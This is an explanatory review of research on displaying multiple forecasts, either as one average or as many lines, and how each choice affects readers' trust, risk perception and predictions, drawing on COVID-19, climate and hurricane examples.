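# One average forecast or several conflicting ones: effects on readers' trust, feelings and predictions

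## What is shown to readers and how its effects are measured

*More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems* (Sarma, Hedayati and Kay, 2025) introduces a difficulty that arises wherever several forecasters predict the same event. In its example, a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella checks three weather apps. Apple Weather gives a 60% chance of rain, AccuWeather 30% and The Weather Channel 25%, and the person has no reason to trust one more than the others.

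The mean of the three figures (their sum divided by three) is 38.3%, and the median (the middle figure when they are put in order) is 30%. Either could serve as a single answer, but neither shows that two apps give a chance of rain well below 50% and one gives a chance above it. Three apps giving 40%, 38% and 37% would have the same mean, so a reader who saw only the mean could not tell whether the apps nearly agreed or clearly disagreed.

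Publishers of forecasts face the same problem on a larger scale. More than 50 research groups have sent predictions to the United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a central repository for epidemic forecasts, and the Canadian government typically uses 24 climate models. A publisher can reduce these predictions to one line on a chart, show them all, or do something in between. Psychologists and data visualization researchers have run experiments on how these choices affect readers.

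### Averages, ensembles and two kinds of uncertainty

An individual forecast is one forecaster's or one model's prediction. A summary forecast combines several individual forecasts, usually by taking their mean or median. The mean and median give different results when one forecast is far from the rest. If Apple Weather had given 90%, the mean would have risen to 48.3% while the median stayed at 30%.

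The mean also depends on which forecasts are included. If a fourth app copies The Weather Channel's 25%, the mean falls to 35%, even though the copy adds no new information about the weather. Sarma and colleagues list this sensitivity to the number of available forecasts among the objections to treating every forecast as equally likely. Some publishers therefore weight the forecasts. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses the plain median of all submitted models for its COVID-19 Forecast Hub, but its *Behind the Model* also describes methods that give more weight to models with better track records.

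The CDC calls its combined forecast an "ensemble", a confusing term because its meaning varies between fields. In weather science, an ensemble is usually a collection of runs of one model, each started from slightly different conditions. *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter* (Zou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in roughly that sense, for many runs or samples within a shared modelling framework. Climate scientists also speak of "multi-model ensembles", meaning a set of different models. An "ensemble chart" may therefore show one line in epidemiology and fifty in meteorology, an ambiguity that the term "summary forecast" avoids.

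Two kinds of uncertainty also need to be distinguished. Apple Weather's 60% chance of rain leaves a 40% chance of a dry day, which is uncertainty stated within one forecast. The gap between that 60% and The Weather Channel's 25% is disagreement between forecasters. Sarma and colleagues call the first "probabilistic uncertainty" and the second "incertitude", meaning doubt about how well the modelling describes reality.

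Forecasters can disagree a lot even when each is confident, and they can agree even when each is unsure. Suppose two forecasters both predict 10°C tomorrow, give or take five degrees. They agree, but both are unsure. If one instead predicts 5°C and the other 15°C, each give or take one degree, both are confident and at least one is badly wrong. The average is 10°C in both cases. When forecasts conflict like this, some decision theorists favour acting on the average, while others favour giving more weight to the worst case.

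A chart can show both the disagreement between forecasts and each forecast's own uncertainty. In *Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts*, Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues (2026) drew two or four forecasts side by side, in high-agreement and low-agreement versions. Some of their charts showed only a median for each forecast, and others added a band or a curve for that forecast's uncertainty.

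### The main displays

The simplest display is a single line for the mean or median, which does not show how far the forecasters differ. An interval plot adds a shaded band around the line that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as 95%. Interval plots are compact and familiar, but the meaning of the band varies between charts. Climate publishers often draw it from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the models' predictions, so its width reflects disagreement among the models. On another chart, an identical-looking band may show the uncertainty in a single model's prediction. Zou and colleagues interviewed three experts who work with multiple models, and one said that people who see a value with reported uncertainty often cannot tell whether it represents the full range of results or a statistical summary.

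A multiple forecast display draws each forecast as its own line. In *Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)*, Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues (2022) distinguish this display, whose lines come from separate forecasting groups, from the weather-style ensemble chart, whose lines are samples from one distribution. Readers infer how uncertain the future is from how far the lines spread and where they bunch, since the chart has no label for this. With dozens of forecasts, the lines cross and cover one another, and people in the field call the result a spaghetti plot.

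A representative subset shows only some of the individual forecast lines, so the rule for choosing them matters a lot. Zou and colleagues cut 22 climate models to nine by marking nine equally spaced percentiles, from the lowest to the highest, and taking the model nearest to each. This rule should keep more lines where forecasts are close together. *Striking a Balance*, by Zou, Wu and colleagues, instead sorted between 24 and 44 epidemic forecasts into eight clusters according to where they ended up after four weeks, then showed one forecast from each cluster. A single forecast could form its own cluster, so this rule preserves outliers, but it also gives an outlier the same number of lines as a cluster of twenty.

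The last option is to show the average and the individual forecasts together, for instance as a heavy line over faint ones. In the rain example, the text could be "38%, from forecasts of 60%, 30% and 25%."

There are, roughly, three positions on which of these a publisher should choose:

- Show the average, because it tends to be more accurate than most of the forecasts that went into it and gives readers one clear number.
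- Show every forecast, because the clusters and outliers are information and readers ought to see that the experts differ.
- Show a few well-chosen forecasts, or the average with the individual forecasts around it, because readers need some sense of the disagreement but cannot take in forty lines.

A direct test of these positions would give some readers the average and others the individual forecasts behind it, but much of the relevant research doesn't make this comparison. *Swaying the Public?*, by Yang, Cai and colleagues, tested four ways of displaying election forecasts during the 2022 US midterms, all using the output of a single model. Its results show how people react to uncertainty in a forecast, and are only indirectly relevant to how they react when forecasters disagree.

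### Measuring trust, feelings and predictions

Studies usually measure trust by asking participants to rate it. Padilla and colleagues had participants rate the graph as a whole on a slider from 0 ("Not at all Trustworthy") to 100 ("Completely Trustworthy"). They let participants decide what "trustworthy" meant, and they note that a low score does not measure distrust, because people do not treat trust and distrust as exact opposites. Yang and colleagues had participants rate a forecast's accuracy, fairness, reliability, trustworthiness and understandability on seven-point scales, then averaged the ratings into "cognitive trust". Two further items, on faith and personal attachment, made up "affective trust". *Striking a Balance* used the same five cognitive items. Scores from the slider and the seven-point scales are not interchangeable, and neither measures whether the forecast deserved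 to be trusted.

Perceived risk is measured in much the same way. In *Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions*, Padilla, Hosseinpour and colleagues (2022) asked people in California and New York four questions: how often someone would come into contact with an infected person in the next two weeks, what the risk of catching the disease was, how many of the symptoms would be severe, and what the risk of effects that required hospital care was. Participants answered for themselves, for a healthy 22-year-old and for a healthy 78-year-old, on scales from 1 to 7. They then looked at one chart for at least a minute and a half and answered all twelve items again. The researchers measured the change between the two rounds. Nobody knows the correct answers, as the researchers acknowledge, so a rise in perceived risk could be an improvement or an overreaction.

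Yang and colleagues measured emotions with ten words from a standard psychological questionnaire, including angry, nervous, sad, relaxed and confident, each rated on a seven-point scale. They averaged the items into a positive and a negative score and kept "surprised" separate. Averaging makes the results easier to read but loses some detail. For example, a chart that left people angrier but less nervous might not change the negative score.

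Surprise has two meanings in this literature. In the election study, it was one of the feelings people reported while looking at a forecast, both before and after the vote. *Striking a Balance* collected each participant's predictions, then revealed the actual outcome as a red dot on the chart and asked how surprising it was, on a slider from 0 (not at all) to 100 (completely). The second measure is more useful for judging a display because it captures how far the outcome fell from what the chart had led the reader to expect.

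Researchers can score readers' predictions against what happened. In the simplest test, readers predict whether deaths will rise, fall or stay the same. In a finer test, they give a best guess. Point error is the distance between that guess and the outcome, so lower is better. Participants in *Striking a Balance* clicked on the chart where they thought the death count would be in four weeks. The researchers measured the vertical gap between the click and the outcome in pixels, which they could compare across displays because every chart was the same size.

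Participants also clicked the highest and lowest outcomes they thought possible. Range accuracy is how often the real outcome falls between those two clicks. It is a poor guide on its own, because a display can raise it simply by prompting people to name wider ranges. For example, the United States recorded 8,457 COVID-19 deaths in the week of 13 November 2021 and 5,716 two weeks later. A reader who had predicted between 0 and 20,000 would have scored a hit despite giving almost no information, while one who had predicted between 6,000 and 8,000 would have scored a miss despite expecting a decline and coming close to its size. The researchers therefore also recorded range width, and a gain in range accuracy is impressive only if the width has stayed about the same.

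### Comparing groups of readers

Most of these experiments assign displays to readers at random. If readers chose their own, those comfortable with graphs might pick the busier charts, and any difference in the results could be due to the readers rather than the charts. Random assignment spreads such traits evenly across the groups, apart from chance differences.

*Striking a Balance* illustrates the problem with recruiting participants for different displays at different times. The researchers added the representative subset display to their first experiment seven weeks after testing the others. The participants who saw it averaged 34 years of age, against about 43 for the whole sample. They made better predictions, felt less surprise and found the task less effortful, but these differences might have come from who was recruited rather than from the display. The researchers therefore ran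 a second experiment with 389 new participants, recruited together, and again found the advantages in point error and surprise, but not the one in effort.

Some studies also show each participant several displays in random order and compare that person's answers across them. This keeps differences between people out of the comparison, but it lets participants judge one display against another, which newspaper readers rarely do.

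Studies usually report a difference in means, which is one group's average score minus another's. Padilla and colleagues randomly assigned 200 people to see charts in colour or in grey. Trust averaged 45 out of 100 for colour and 49.8 for grey, a difference of 4.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 9.2). The interval excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The effect is still small, because individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 24 points, five times the difference. Papers often report such a difference as a coefficient, β, relative to a reference display.

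Effects on yes-or-no outcomes such as range accuracy are measured with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. If half of one group's ranges contain the actual result, that group's odds are 1. If 60% of another group's ranges do, its odds are 1.5, and the odds ratio between the groups is 1.5 divided by 1, or 1.5. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. An odds ratio is easy to mistake for a ratio of probabilities, but an odds ratio of 2.25 would raise a 50% success rate to 69% and a 90% success rate only to 95%.

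In the second experiment in *Striking a Balance*, one display merged neighbouring forecasts at each time point and joined the merged points with straight lines. Compared with a chart of every forecast, it had a coefficient of 0.81 for range accuracy. The paper does not label the scale, but for a yes-or-no outcome the coefficient is most likely the natural logarithm of an odds ratio, which would make the ratio about 2.25. Readers who saw the merged display also drew ranges 43 pixels wider, on a base of about 160, so at least part of their better score probably came from the extra width.

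## The case for showing a single average

People who favour a single combined forecast usually start with accuracy. The mean or median of many forecasts tends to be closer to the outcome than a typical forecast in the set, so a publisher with room for one line on a chart should draw that one. Readers can also take it in within seconds, without having to reconcile a dozen predictions in their heads. They may do that badly, and they would have to do it without knowing which forecasters had been right before.

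### Why averaging reduces error

The accuracy claim rests partly on algebra. Call one forecast x, the mean of all the forecasts m, and the outcome y. A forecaster's error, x − y, is the sum of two distances: from the forecast to the mean (x − m) and from the mean to the outcome (m − y). Squaring that sum gives:

(x − y)² = (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − y) + (m − y)²

Now average each term over all the forecasters. The middle term vanishes, because distances above the mean exactly cancel distances below it. The left side becomes the forecasters' mean squared error, and the first term on the right becomes the variance of their forecasts, a measure of how much they disagree. Rearranging gives:

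squared error of the mean = forecasters' mean squared error − variance of their forecasts

The squared error of the average forecast equals the forecasters' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. Machine learning researchers call this the error-ambiguity decomposition. Variance is never negative, so the average forecast's squared error cannot exceed the forecasters' average squared error, and it is smaller whenever any two of them disagree.

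Suppose three forecasters predict 40, 55 and 85, and the outcome is 50. The mean forecast is 60.

| Forecast | Squared error (outcome 50) | Squared distance from the mean (60) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 400 |
| 55 | 25 | 25 |
| 85 | 1,225 | 625 |
| Average | 450 | 350 |

The identity gives 450 − 350 = 100, which matches the direct calculation, since 60 misses 50 by 10.

But the forecaster who said 55 missed by only 5 and did better than the average, and the one who said 40 missed by 10 and tied with it. The average looks good only because the forecaster who said 85 was badly wrong, which made the forecasters' average score worse. So the identity guarantees that the average forecast does better than the forecasters' average score, but not that it does better than most of them, let alone the best one.

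The algebra also doesn't justify publishers seeking out disagreement for its own sake. A wild forecast raises the variance, but it usually raises the mean squared error too. Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, recombined models from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub into sets of different sizes and took the median of each set. They found no clear link between how much the models in a set differed and how well the combined forecast did. This doesn't contradict the algebra, which applies to the squared error of a mean, whereas they scored medians and their stated intervals. But the finding suggests that picking models for their variety may bring little benefit in practice.

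### How well averages have done

For *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) paid nearly 10,000 online workers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes. They gave different groups different incentives, such as piece rates, donations to charity or comparisons with other workers. They then showed academic economists and psychologists the results for three groups and asked them to forecast the average scores of 15 others. Of the 314 academics they contacted, 208 gave a full set of forecasts.

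Over the 15 treatments, the mean forecast missed by an average of 93 points, about 5% of the typical score. The individual experts missed by an average of 169 points, and 96% of them were less accurate than the mean forecast.

The advantage was much smaller for any one treatment. On average, 37% of the experts came closer to the result than the mean forecast did, and in several treatments a majority did. The mean did better overall because it was rarely far off, while the experts who beat it on one treatment often did poorly on the next. This steadiness would help a reader who follows forecasts every week more than one who looks up a single forecast.

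The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub has a similar record. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared the Hub's combined forecast of weekly deaths with forecasts from 26 contributed models over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. It used the weighted interval score, which rises with the width of a forecast's intervals and rises further when the outcome falls outside them, so lower is better. It then compared each model with a naive baseline that carried the latest week's deaths forward.

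The combined forecast had 39% less error than the baseline, the lowest error of any model. The best individual model had 37% less, but nine of the 26 contributed models did no better than the baseline. Only the combined forecast beat the baseline in every location. It ranked in the top half for more than 75% of the outcomes it predicted, though it was the best forecast less often than any other model. That is probably a good trade for a public health agency that has to publish something every week.

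Combined forecasts did less well on COVID-19 cases than on deaths, which are easier to predict. Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, compared a median forecast with its component models in 32 countries. The median forecast did better than three-quarters of the models in 30 countries for deaths, but in 22 for cases. Its case forecasts also became increasingly overconfident the further ahead they extended.

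### Why not show the best forecaster instead?

An average is useful because the best forecaster is hard to identify in advance. The usual signs of expertise were little help in DellaVigna and Pope's study. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and experts who had published on the topic of a treatment did not predict its results more accurately. The experts wrongly expected highly cited colleagues to be more accurate. Members of the public choosing among conflicting forecasts would probably rely on reputation too.

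Past accuracy is a better guide, but it can mislead when conditions change. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) describes a model, Karlen-pypm, that alone predicted rapid growth in US cases at the start of the Delta wave in July 2021. It had the best score by a wide margin. It then predicted continued growth as the wave began to fade, and within a few weeks it had the worst score. Combined forecasts that weighted models by recent performance gave Karlen-pypm more influence just as its accuracy fell.

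Weighting worked better for deaths, where a few models were good for months at a time. Influenza lies in between. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) studied three US flu seasons in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*. They found that some weighted combination did better than the plain median in each season, but it was not the same combination each time. In 2022–23, weighted means of national forecasts had between 2.3 and 3.6 times the median's error. Two seasons later, a weighted mean was the best national forecast, with 20% less error than the median.

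A single forecaster can still be more accurate than the average over a whole season. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that writes and repeatedly improves forecasting programs. In a retrospective test on US COVID-19 hospitalizations in 2024–25, its model had an average error score of 26, against 29 for the Hub's combined forecast. Results like this weaken the claim that an average is the most accurate forecast available, but they have little effect on the argument for averaging when a publisher has several forecasters of similar or uncertain quality.

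### When averaging fails

Averaging removes errors that point in different directions, but not an error that every forecaster shares. If the outcome is 50 and the forecasts are 60, 70 and 80, the forecasters miss by 20 on average, and their mean is also 20 too high. The squared-error identity still gives the mean a small advantage, with a squared error of 400 against an average of about 467 for the individual forecasts.

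DellaVigna and Pope asked online workers to forecast the same treatments as the academics. The workers' average ranking of the treatments had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ranking, compared with 0.83 for the academics. But the workers underestimated how hard people would work. In an earlier version of *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) reported that a quarter of these workers set their forecasts at least 200 points too low on average. Recruiting more of the same people would have made the average more stable but no more accurate.

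Partly shared errors limit the gains from averaging in the same way. Suppose each forecaster's error has a variance of 100, with no overall bias. If the errors are unrelated, the average forecast has an error variance of 20 with five forecasters and 5 with 20 forecasters. If any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 60 with five forecasters and 52.5 with 20, and adding more forecasters cannot bring it below 50.

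This helps explain why averaging a handful of forecasts gives most of the benefit. In DellaVigna and Pope's data, averaging five experts' forecasts cut the typical error from 169 points to 114, and averaging 20 cut it to 99, close to the 93 achieved by averaging all 208. Becker and colleagues saw the largest improvements between two and four models, and advise organisers to collect about four to six and take their unweighted median.

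Epidemic models share errors when accurate forecasts matter most. Cramer and colleagues found that the models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. The combined forecast did the same. Nearly all the contributed models used reported case counts as an input, which may be part of the reason, though the study wasn't designed to test that. Fifty models based on the same recent trend provide much less information than fifty independent forecasts would.

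### When the median is safer than the mean

As the weather app example showed, one extreme forecast can pull the mean a long way without moving the median. Something similar happened with real epidemic forecasts. In February 2021, Ohio reported a large backlog of COVID-19 deaths all at once, which caused a spike in the official data until the data providers spread the deaths over earlier dates a week later. Some models treated the spike as a real rise in deaths, and the forecasts for Ohio differed by several orders of magnitude. Ray and colleagues found that the mean and the median had similar scores in most weeks, but that the mean occasionally failed badly, generally because of extreme forecasts like these. The Hub had already switched from the mean to the median in July 2020, partly because of the same team's experiments.

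The median has drawbacks as well. The guarantee in the error identity applies only to the mean. If two forecasters say 40, one says 85 and the outcome is 85, the median is 40, and its squared error (2,025) is larger than the forecasters' average squared error (1,350). The mean is 55, with a squared error of 900. A median largely ignores a single outlying forecast, whether it results from a software error or is the only one to predict a new wave.

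Ray and colleagues also found that median-based forecasts ran lower than mean-based ones. This made them less accurate for cases, which the combined forecasts already tended to underpredict. So the choice depends on which mistake is more likely. The median is the safer default with many volunteer teams and messy data, while a mean makes more sense for a small group of forecasters whose work someone has checked.

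### The editorial case

Some newsrooms keep their charts simple to avoid crowding. Garro, Wisbar and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty*, held a one-day workshop in Hamburg in May 2025 with 11 data journalists from seven German and Swiss newsrooms, who repeatedly raised concerns about crowded charts. One participant said that when an election chart shows an uncertainty band for each of several parties, "it simply becomes visually very, very full and complex". Lines overlap and the smaller parties become hard to tell apart, so some teams leave the bands out.

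The journalists also wanted to keep the point of the story clear. One said that their team deliberately avoided drawing attention to overlapping ranges because it wanted to show that one party was ahead of another. They write on daily deadlines for a general audience that often reads on phones, and they feared that a complicated graphic would drive readers away or let partisans cherry-pick. A single average meets most of these concerns because it provides one number for the headline and leaves partisans no other forecasts to choose from.

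However, a clear message can be wrong. If two parties' ranges overlap a lot, the lead in the headline may not exist. Garro and colleagues therefore suggest that a short note about uncertainty may be enough when one party is clearly ahead, but that a close race needs visible ranges.

The participants had doubts about simple displays too. They thought that trend lines in poll charts could "suggest a level of accuracy that does not actually exist", and some discussed plotting each institute's polls as separate points instead. They also admitted that they often chose displays by intuition and knew little about how readers understood the results. The workshop is good evidence of the pressures on a newsroom, but it can't show that readers give up on busier charts. Much of the discussion concerned sampling error in polls, which is a different problem from disagreement among forecasters.

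### An accurate average and an overconfident reader

The most serious objection is that even an accurate average may mislead readers. In the example of 40, 55 and 85, a lone "60" leaves out the variance of 350 that made the average look good. The reader may reasonably assume that the experts more or less agree, and plan for 60.

In a related mistake, which psychologists call the deterministic construal error, people read an uncertain forecast as a definite one even when the graphic shows the uncertainty. Leaving the uncertainty out is unlikely to help. For someone deciding how many hospital beds to prepare, the best single guess may matter less than how bad things could plausibly get.

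Defenders of the average can answer that a publisher should add an interval. This works if the interval reflects the disagreement, but it may not. The COVID-19 Hub combines forecasts one quantile at a time, taking the median of the lower limits, the median of the upper limits, and so on. The two confident forecasters in the earlier example predict 5°C and 15°C, each give or take one degree. Their lower limits are 4 and 14, and their upper limits are 6 and 16, so this method produces a band from 9 to 11. Both forecasters would consider a temperature in that band very unlikely. Pooling their probabilities instead would give a range of roughly 4 to 16, which would at least show readers that the temperature is uncertain, although it would hide that the predictions form two separate groups.

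The effect is less extreme with dozens of models, but it doesn't disappear. Ray and colleagues found that the combined 95% intervals tended to rank near the middle of the individual models' intervals in width. The combined interval was therefore about as wide as a typical model's, however far apart the models were.

The combined intervals for deaths did fairly well overall. Cramer and colleagues found that the 95% intervals contained the outcome 90% of the time, but less than 80% of the time during selected waves in North Dakota and Florida. Most individual models' intervals contained the outcome less often than the combined ones, and three models' intervals did so only about a third of the time. Readers who picked one model at random would therefore usually have done worse than readers of the combined forecast. Readers who saw all the models would also have seen narrow, unreliable intervals,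 but they could have seen how far apart those intervals were.

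## The case for showing every forecast

Sarma and colleagues point out that different forecasts rest on different assumptions and information, so a gap between two of them can alert a reader to an open question on which the outcome depends. A publisher who shows only the average removes that clue. The publisher also decides for the reader how to weight the forecasts, because a plain average treats each one as equally likely to be right. Decision theorists call this assumption the principle of indifference.

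Adding an interval to the average helps, since readers can at least see from a wide interval that the forecasters differ. But readers may need different plans for two sets of forecasts with the same average and interval width.

### An average that nobody predicted

Suppose ten research groups forecast how many COVID-19 patients a region's hospitals will have in four weeks. Five expect a new variant to take over and predict 780, 790, 800, 810 and 820. The other five expect it to die out and predict 180, 190, 200, 210 and 220. The mean and median are both 500, but the nearest forecasts are 220 and 780. A manager who prepares 500 beds will have about 300 too few if the first five groups are right, or about 300 too many if the other five are.

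The mean still passes the accuracy test its defenders use. If the outcome is 200, the mean's squared error is 90,000, about half the forecasters' average of 180,200, but that lower error does little to help the manager.

A band from 180 to 820 would look the same if the ten forecasts were evenly spaced between those limits. Many readers may also picture a bell curve (a normal distribution, in which outcomes become less likely the further they are from the mean). The ten forecasts have a standard deviation of about 300, and a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation gives a 65% chance of an outcome between 220 and 780, a range that contains none of the forecasts.

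Ten separate lines make the gap obvious, so the manager can ask why the groups differ, watch the data on the variant, and drop half the forecasts once the answer is clear. The case for showing every forecast is stronger when the groups are unequal. With eight forecasts near 200 and two near 800, the median would be close to 200, and a chart of the median alone would hide the two high forecasts. This does not establish whether people would act more cautiously after seeing them.

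One fair reply is that clusters can mislead. Ten forecasts will sometimes bunch by chance, and five groups that use the same data and similar code may produce little more than one forecast repeated five times. A chart of lines doesn't show this. Another fair reply is that the truth may lie in the empty middle, for instance if the variant takes over in only half the region.

Second, a publisher could keep a summary but choose a better one. *Uncertainty Visualization* (Padilla, Kay and Hullman, 2020) recommends displays such as violin plots, which are wider where outcomes are more likely, because they preserve the shape and the outliers that an interval can lose. A violin plot of the ten forecasts would have two bulges, but it would not show the manager which groups were in each, so it would not connect the clusters to the assumption about the variant.

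### Can readers see the shape?

All this assumes that ordinary readers can see the overall pattern in a chart with many forecast lines. Zou and colleagues tested that assumption in *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter*, using two preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and planned analyses recorded in advance. Two of the three experts they had interviewed beforehand thought misunderstandings were especially likely when a publisher combines several forecasts into one summary. One expert also said that people tend to pick just one scenario because they lack time, which could equally be an argument for giving them a good summary.

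The first experiment recruited 480 American adults, matched to the national population by age, sex and ethnicity, and analysed answers from 440. Each person saw temperature projections up to 2099 in one of four displays:

- all 22 climate models as separate lines
- nine of the 22
- a median line with a 95% band
- a median line with a 95% band and a narrower 50% band inside it.

The researchers also varied the forecasts themselves. Some participants saw the climate models' real output, while others saw artificial sets that the researchers built from it, with the forecasts spread evenly, bunched in a bell curve, or split into two clusters. The two clusters were centred 1.8 or 2.5 degrees above and below the median, depending on the emissions scenario. Each participant saw one type of display and one shape of distribution, under low, intermediate and high emissions.

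They then did three tasks. In the first, they picked which of four small line charts best matched the overall pattern, or answered that none did. In the second, they made the same kind of choice for the year 2099 alone, with strips of marks instead of line charts. In the third, they chose which of two high temperatures was a realistic upper limit. One was at or above the highest forecast, and the other was slightly below it.

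People who saw all 22 lines were the best at recognising the shape. The largest difference was for evenly spread forecasts on the first task, where their probability of answering correctly was 0.64 higher than that of people who saw the two-band plot. The 95% credible interval was 0.43 to 0.81, which means that, given the data and the statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true difference lies in that range.

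That was the most favourable of many comparisons. The table gives counts for all of them across the four shapes and the first two tasks. An advantage is "clear" if its credible interval excludes zero.

| Comparison | Clear advantage | Same direction, uncertain | No advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 lines over interval plots | 11 of 16 | 5 | 0 |
| 9 lines over interval plots | 9 of 16 | 5 | 2 |
| 22 lines over 9 lines | 4 of 8 | 2 | 2 |

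The advantage of 22 lines over interval plots was smaller on the second task. It was clear in all eight comparisons on the first task, but in only three of eight on the second. The answer options probably explain part of the difference. On the first task they were charts of 15 lines, so someone who had just seen a line chart could pick the option that resembled it, while someone who had seen a shaded band had to convert it into lines. Zou and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The strips of marks used on the second task are a fairer test, though they also represent each forecast separately.

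The result for two clusters, which matters most to the argument, is mixed. On the first task, people who saw 22 lines recognised the clusters more often than people who saw bands. For 2099 alone, their advantage was uncertain, and people who saw nine lines did no better than those who saw an interval plot. So readers of a full chart seem to notice that forecasts split into two groups over time, but it's less clear that they can tell how the forecasts are distributed on a given date.

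### The bell curve in the reader's head

People who saw interval plots were also more likely than people who saw lines to choose a bell curve when the forecasts did not form one. The difference was clear in 10 of 12 comparisons for the two-band plot and in six of 12 for the single-band plot. The second band may strengthen the impression of a bell curve because it draws a denser core around the median, although the experiment did not isolate the reason.

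When the forecasts really did form a bell curve, people who saw interval plots chose the bell curve less often than people who saw lines, at least on the first task. Zou and colleagues had expected the displays to perform about equally. The result is also hard to square with the idea that a band simply makes people think of a bell curve, since people who saw bands should then have done well here. Perhaps many of them had little idea of the shape and were guessing, with a lean towards the bell curve. Trouble matching a band to a line chart would have the same effect.

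Other research suggests that bands are not the only charts that lead readers to assume something like a bell curve. Tak, Toet and van Erp (2014), in *The Perception of Visual Uncertainty Representation by Non-Experts*, asked 140 people to judge the chance that a boundary between two layers of earth passed through a given point. With each of the seven ways of drawing the uncertainty, most people answered as if they had something close to a bell curve in mind. The study had no rival forecasts to compare, but its results make it unlikely that changing the chart will stop everyone from making this assumption.

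Showing each value as a separate mark seems to help people judge spread. Newburger, Correll and Elmqvist (2023), in *Fitting Bell Curves to Data Distributions using Visualization*, had online participants fit a bell curve to data in histograms, box plots and strip plots, which draw one mark for each value. People located the centre fairly well but generally made the curve too wide, as if trying to cover every data point. They were most accurate with strip plots. In a comparison closer to forecasting, *Graphical uncertainty representations for ensemble predictions* reports that summary plots led people to overestimate probabilities substantially, while a spaghetti plot produced the smallest overall bias. People less comfortable with numbers made larger errors.

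### The furthest line becomes the limit

The most consistent finding of the climate experiment was that people who saw lines were more likely than people who saw bands to accept the higher temperature as realistic. This held in all 16 comparisons. A 95% band leaves out the most extreme values, so it ends below the hottest model's forecast, and readers apparently took the range on the chart as the full range of what could happen. Padilla and colleagues had seen the same habit with charts of two and four forecasts.

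Supporters of full disclosure favour showing each forecast as a line because a reader who plans for the edge of a 95% band ignores a future that at least one model predicts. But a reader who treats the most extreme line as the worst case is relying on a single model, and a faulty one can make the worst case look more extreme than it should. The real climate may also fall outside the range of all 22 models.

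A publisher might therefore draw every forecast but make some less prominent. Zou and colleagues tested this with the nine-line chart in their second experiment, recruiting 900 people and analysing answers from 796. They weighted each line by how many other forecasts ended near it in 2099, then made the isolated forecasts thinner or fainter. They tried five strengths of each treatment on the real forecasts, the bell curve and the two clusters.

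The weighting had almost no effect on how well people recognised the shape. Only one of 60 comparisons with the unweighted chart showed a clear improvement, no more than chance would produce. Zou and colleagues welcome this result because a designer could use thickness or faintness to show something else about a forecast, such as its track record, without distorting the overall picture. They have not tested weights of that kind.

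Fading the most isolated forecasts changed the perceived limit. In the two-cluster set, drawing them at 26% opacity cut the probability of choosing the higher temperature by 23 percentage points (credible interval 4 to 43). At 10% opacity the drop was 14 points and uncertain, which is odd because fainter lines should have had a larger effect. Thinning the lines had no reliable effect.

The unweighted comparison group came from the first experiment, so chance differences between the two rounds of recruitment could have affected these figures. However, within the same round, people who saw the 26% lines also tended to choose the higher temperature less often than people who saw the 75% lines. They had not simply overlooked the faint lines, since only 2% of participants said they could not see the faintest two, while 24% chose the lower temperature.

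Readers thus seem to treat a faint forecast as an unlikely one, which is useful if the forecast really is unlikely. But a rule that fades forecasts that differ from the rest would have faded Karlen-pypm in July 2021, when it was the only model to predict the rapid growth of the Delta wave.

Both experiments measured what people saw in a chart, but not whether they trusted it, predicted the outcome more accurately or made better decisions. A reader could recognise two clusters without knowing what to do about them.

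### Hurricane cones

Hurricane maps provide an older test of the same choice. The US National Hurricane Center publishes a "cone of uncertainty", which starts at the storm's present position and widens along its expected path. According to Scientific American's *Visualizing Uncertain Weather*, the Center sets the width so that two-thirds of its own past forecast errors, over a five-year sample, would fall inside. The width therefore does not grow when the current models disagree more than usual.

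Many people misread the forecast cone. Skeptical Science reports that a University of Miami team under Scotney Evans surveyed over 2,800 people in Florida, and nearly half of them thought the cone showed every path a storm might take. The cone is drawn so that about a third of storm centres are expected to fall outside it.

The widening of the cone also misleads readers about damage. Padilla's *The cognitive science of uncertainty visualization* describes an experiment in which 200 students looked at hurricane maps and rated the damage to an oil rig from 1 (none) to 7 (severe). Some saw a version of the cone, some a single track and others a set of possible tracks. Students who saw a cone expected more damage along the storm's central path at the later of two times, where the cone is wider, than at the earlier one. Those who saw the set of tracks expected less damage at the later time.

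In *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017) showed students a map of a hurricane's forecast path, drawn either as a cone or as a set of tracks. They gave the students the storm's initial size or wind speed and asked what it would be when the storm reached a rig. The right answer was no change, since neither map contained information about size or wind speed. At the centre of the path, students who saw the cone estimated a larger increase than students who saw tracks, by about 0.7 of a step on a nine-step scale for size and 0.85 of a step for wind speed. Afterwards, 70% of the cone group agreed that the display showed the hurricane getting larger, compared with 39% of the track group.

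Tracks were better here, but nearly four in ten people who saw them still mistakenly thought the storm was growing. Students who saw tracks also lowered their estimates of wind speed more steeply away from the centre, where the lines were sparser, as though closer lines meant stronger wind. The participants were University of Utah students, only about 3% of whom had ever experienced a hurricane, so people on the Gulf Coast might read both maps differently.

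### When a line crosses your house

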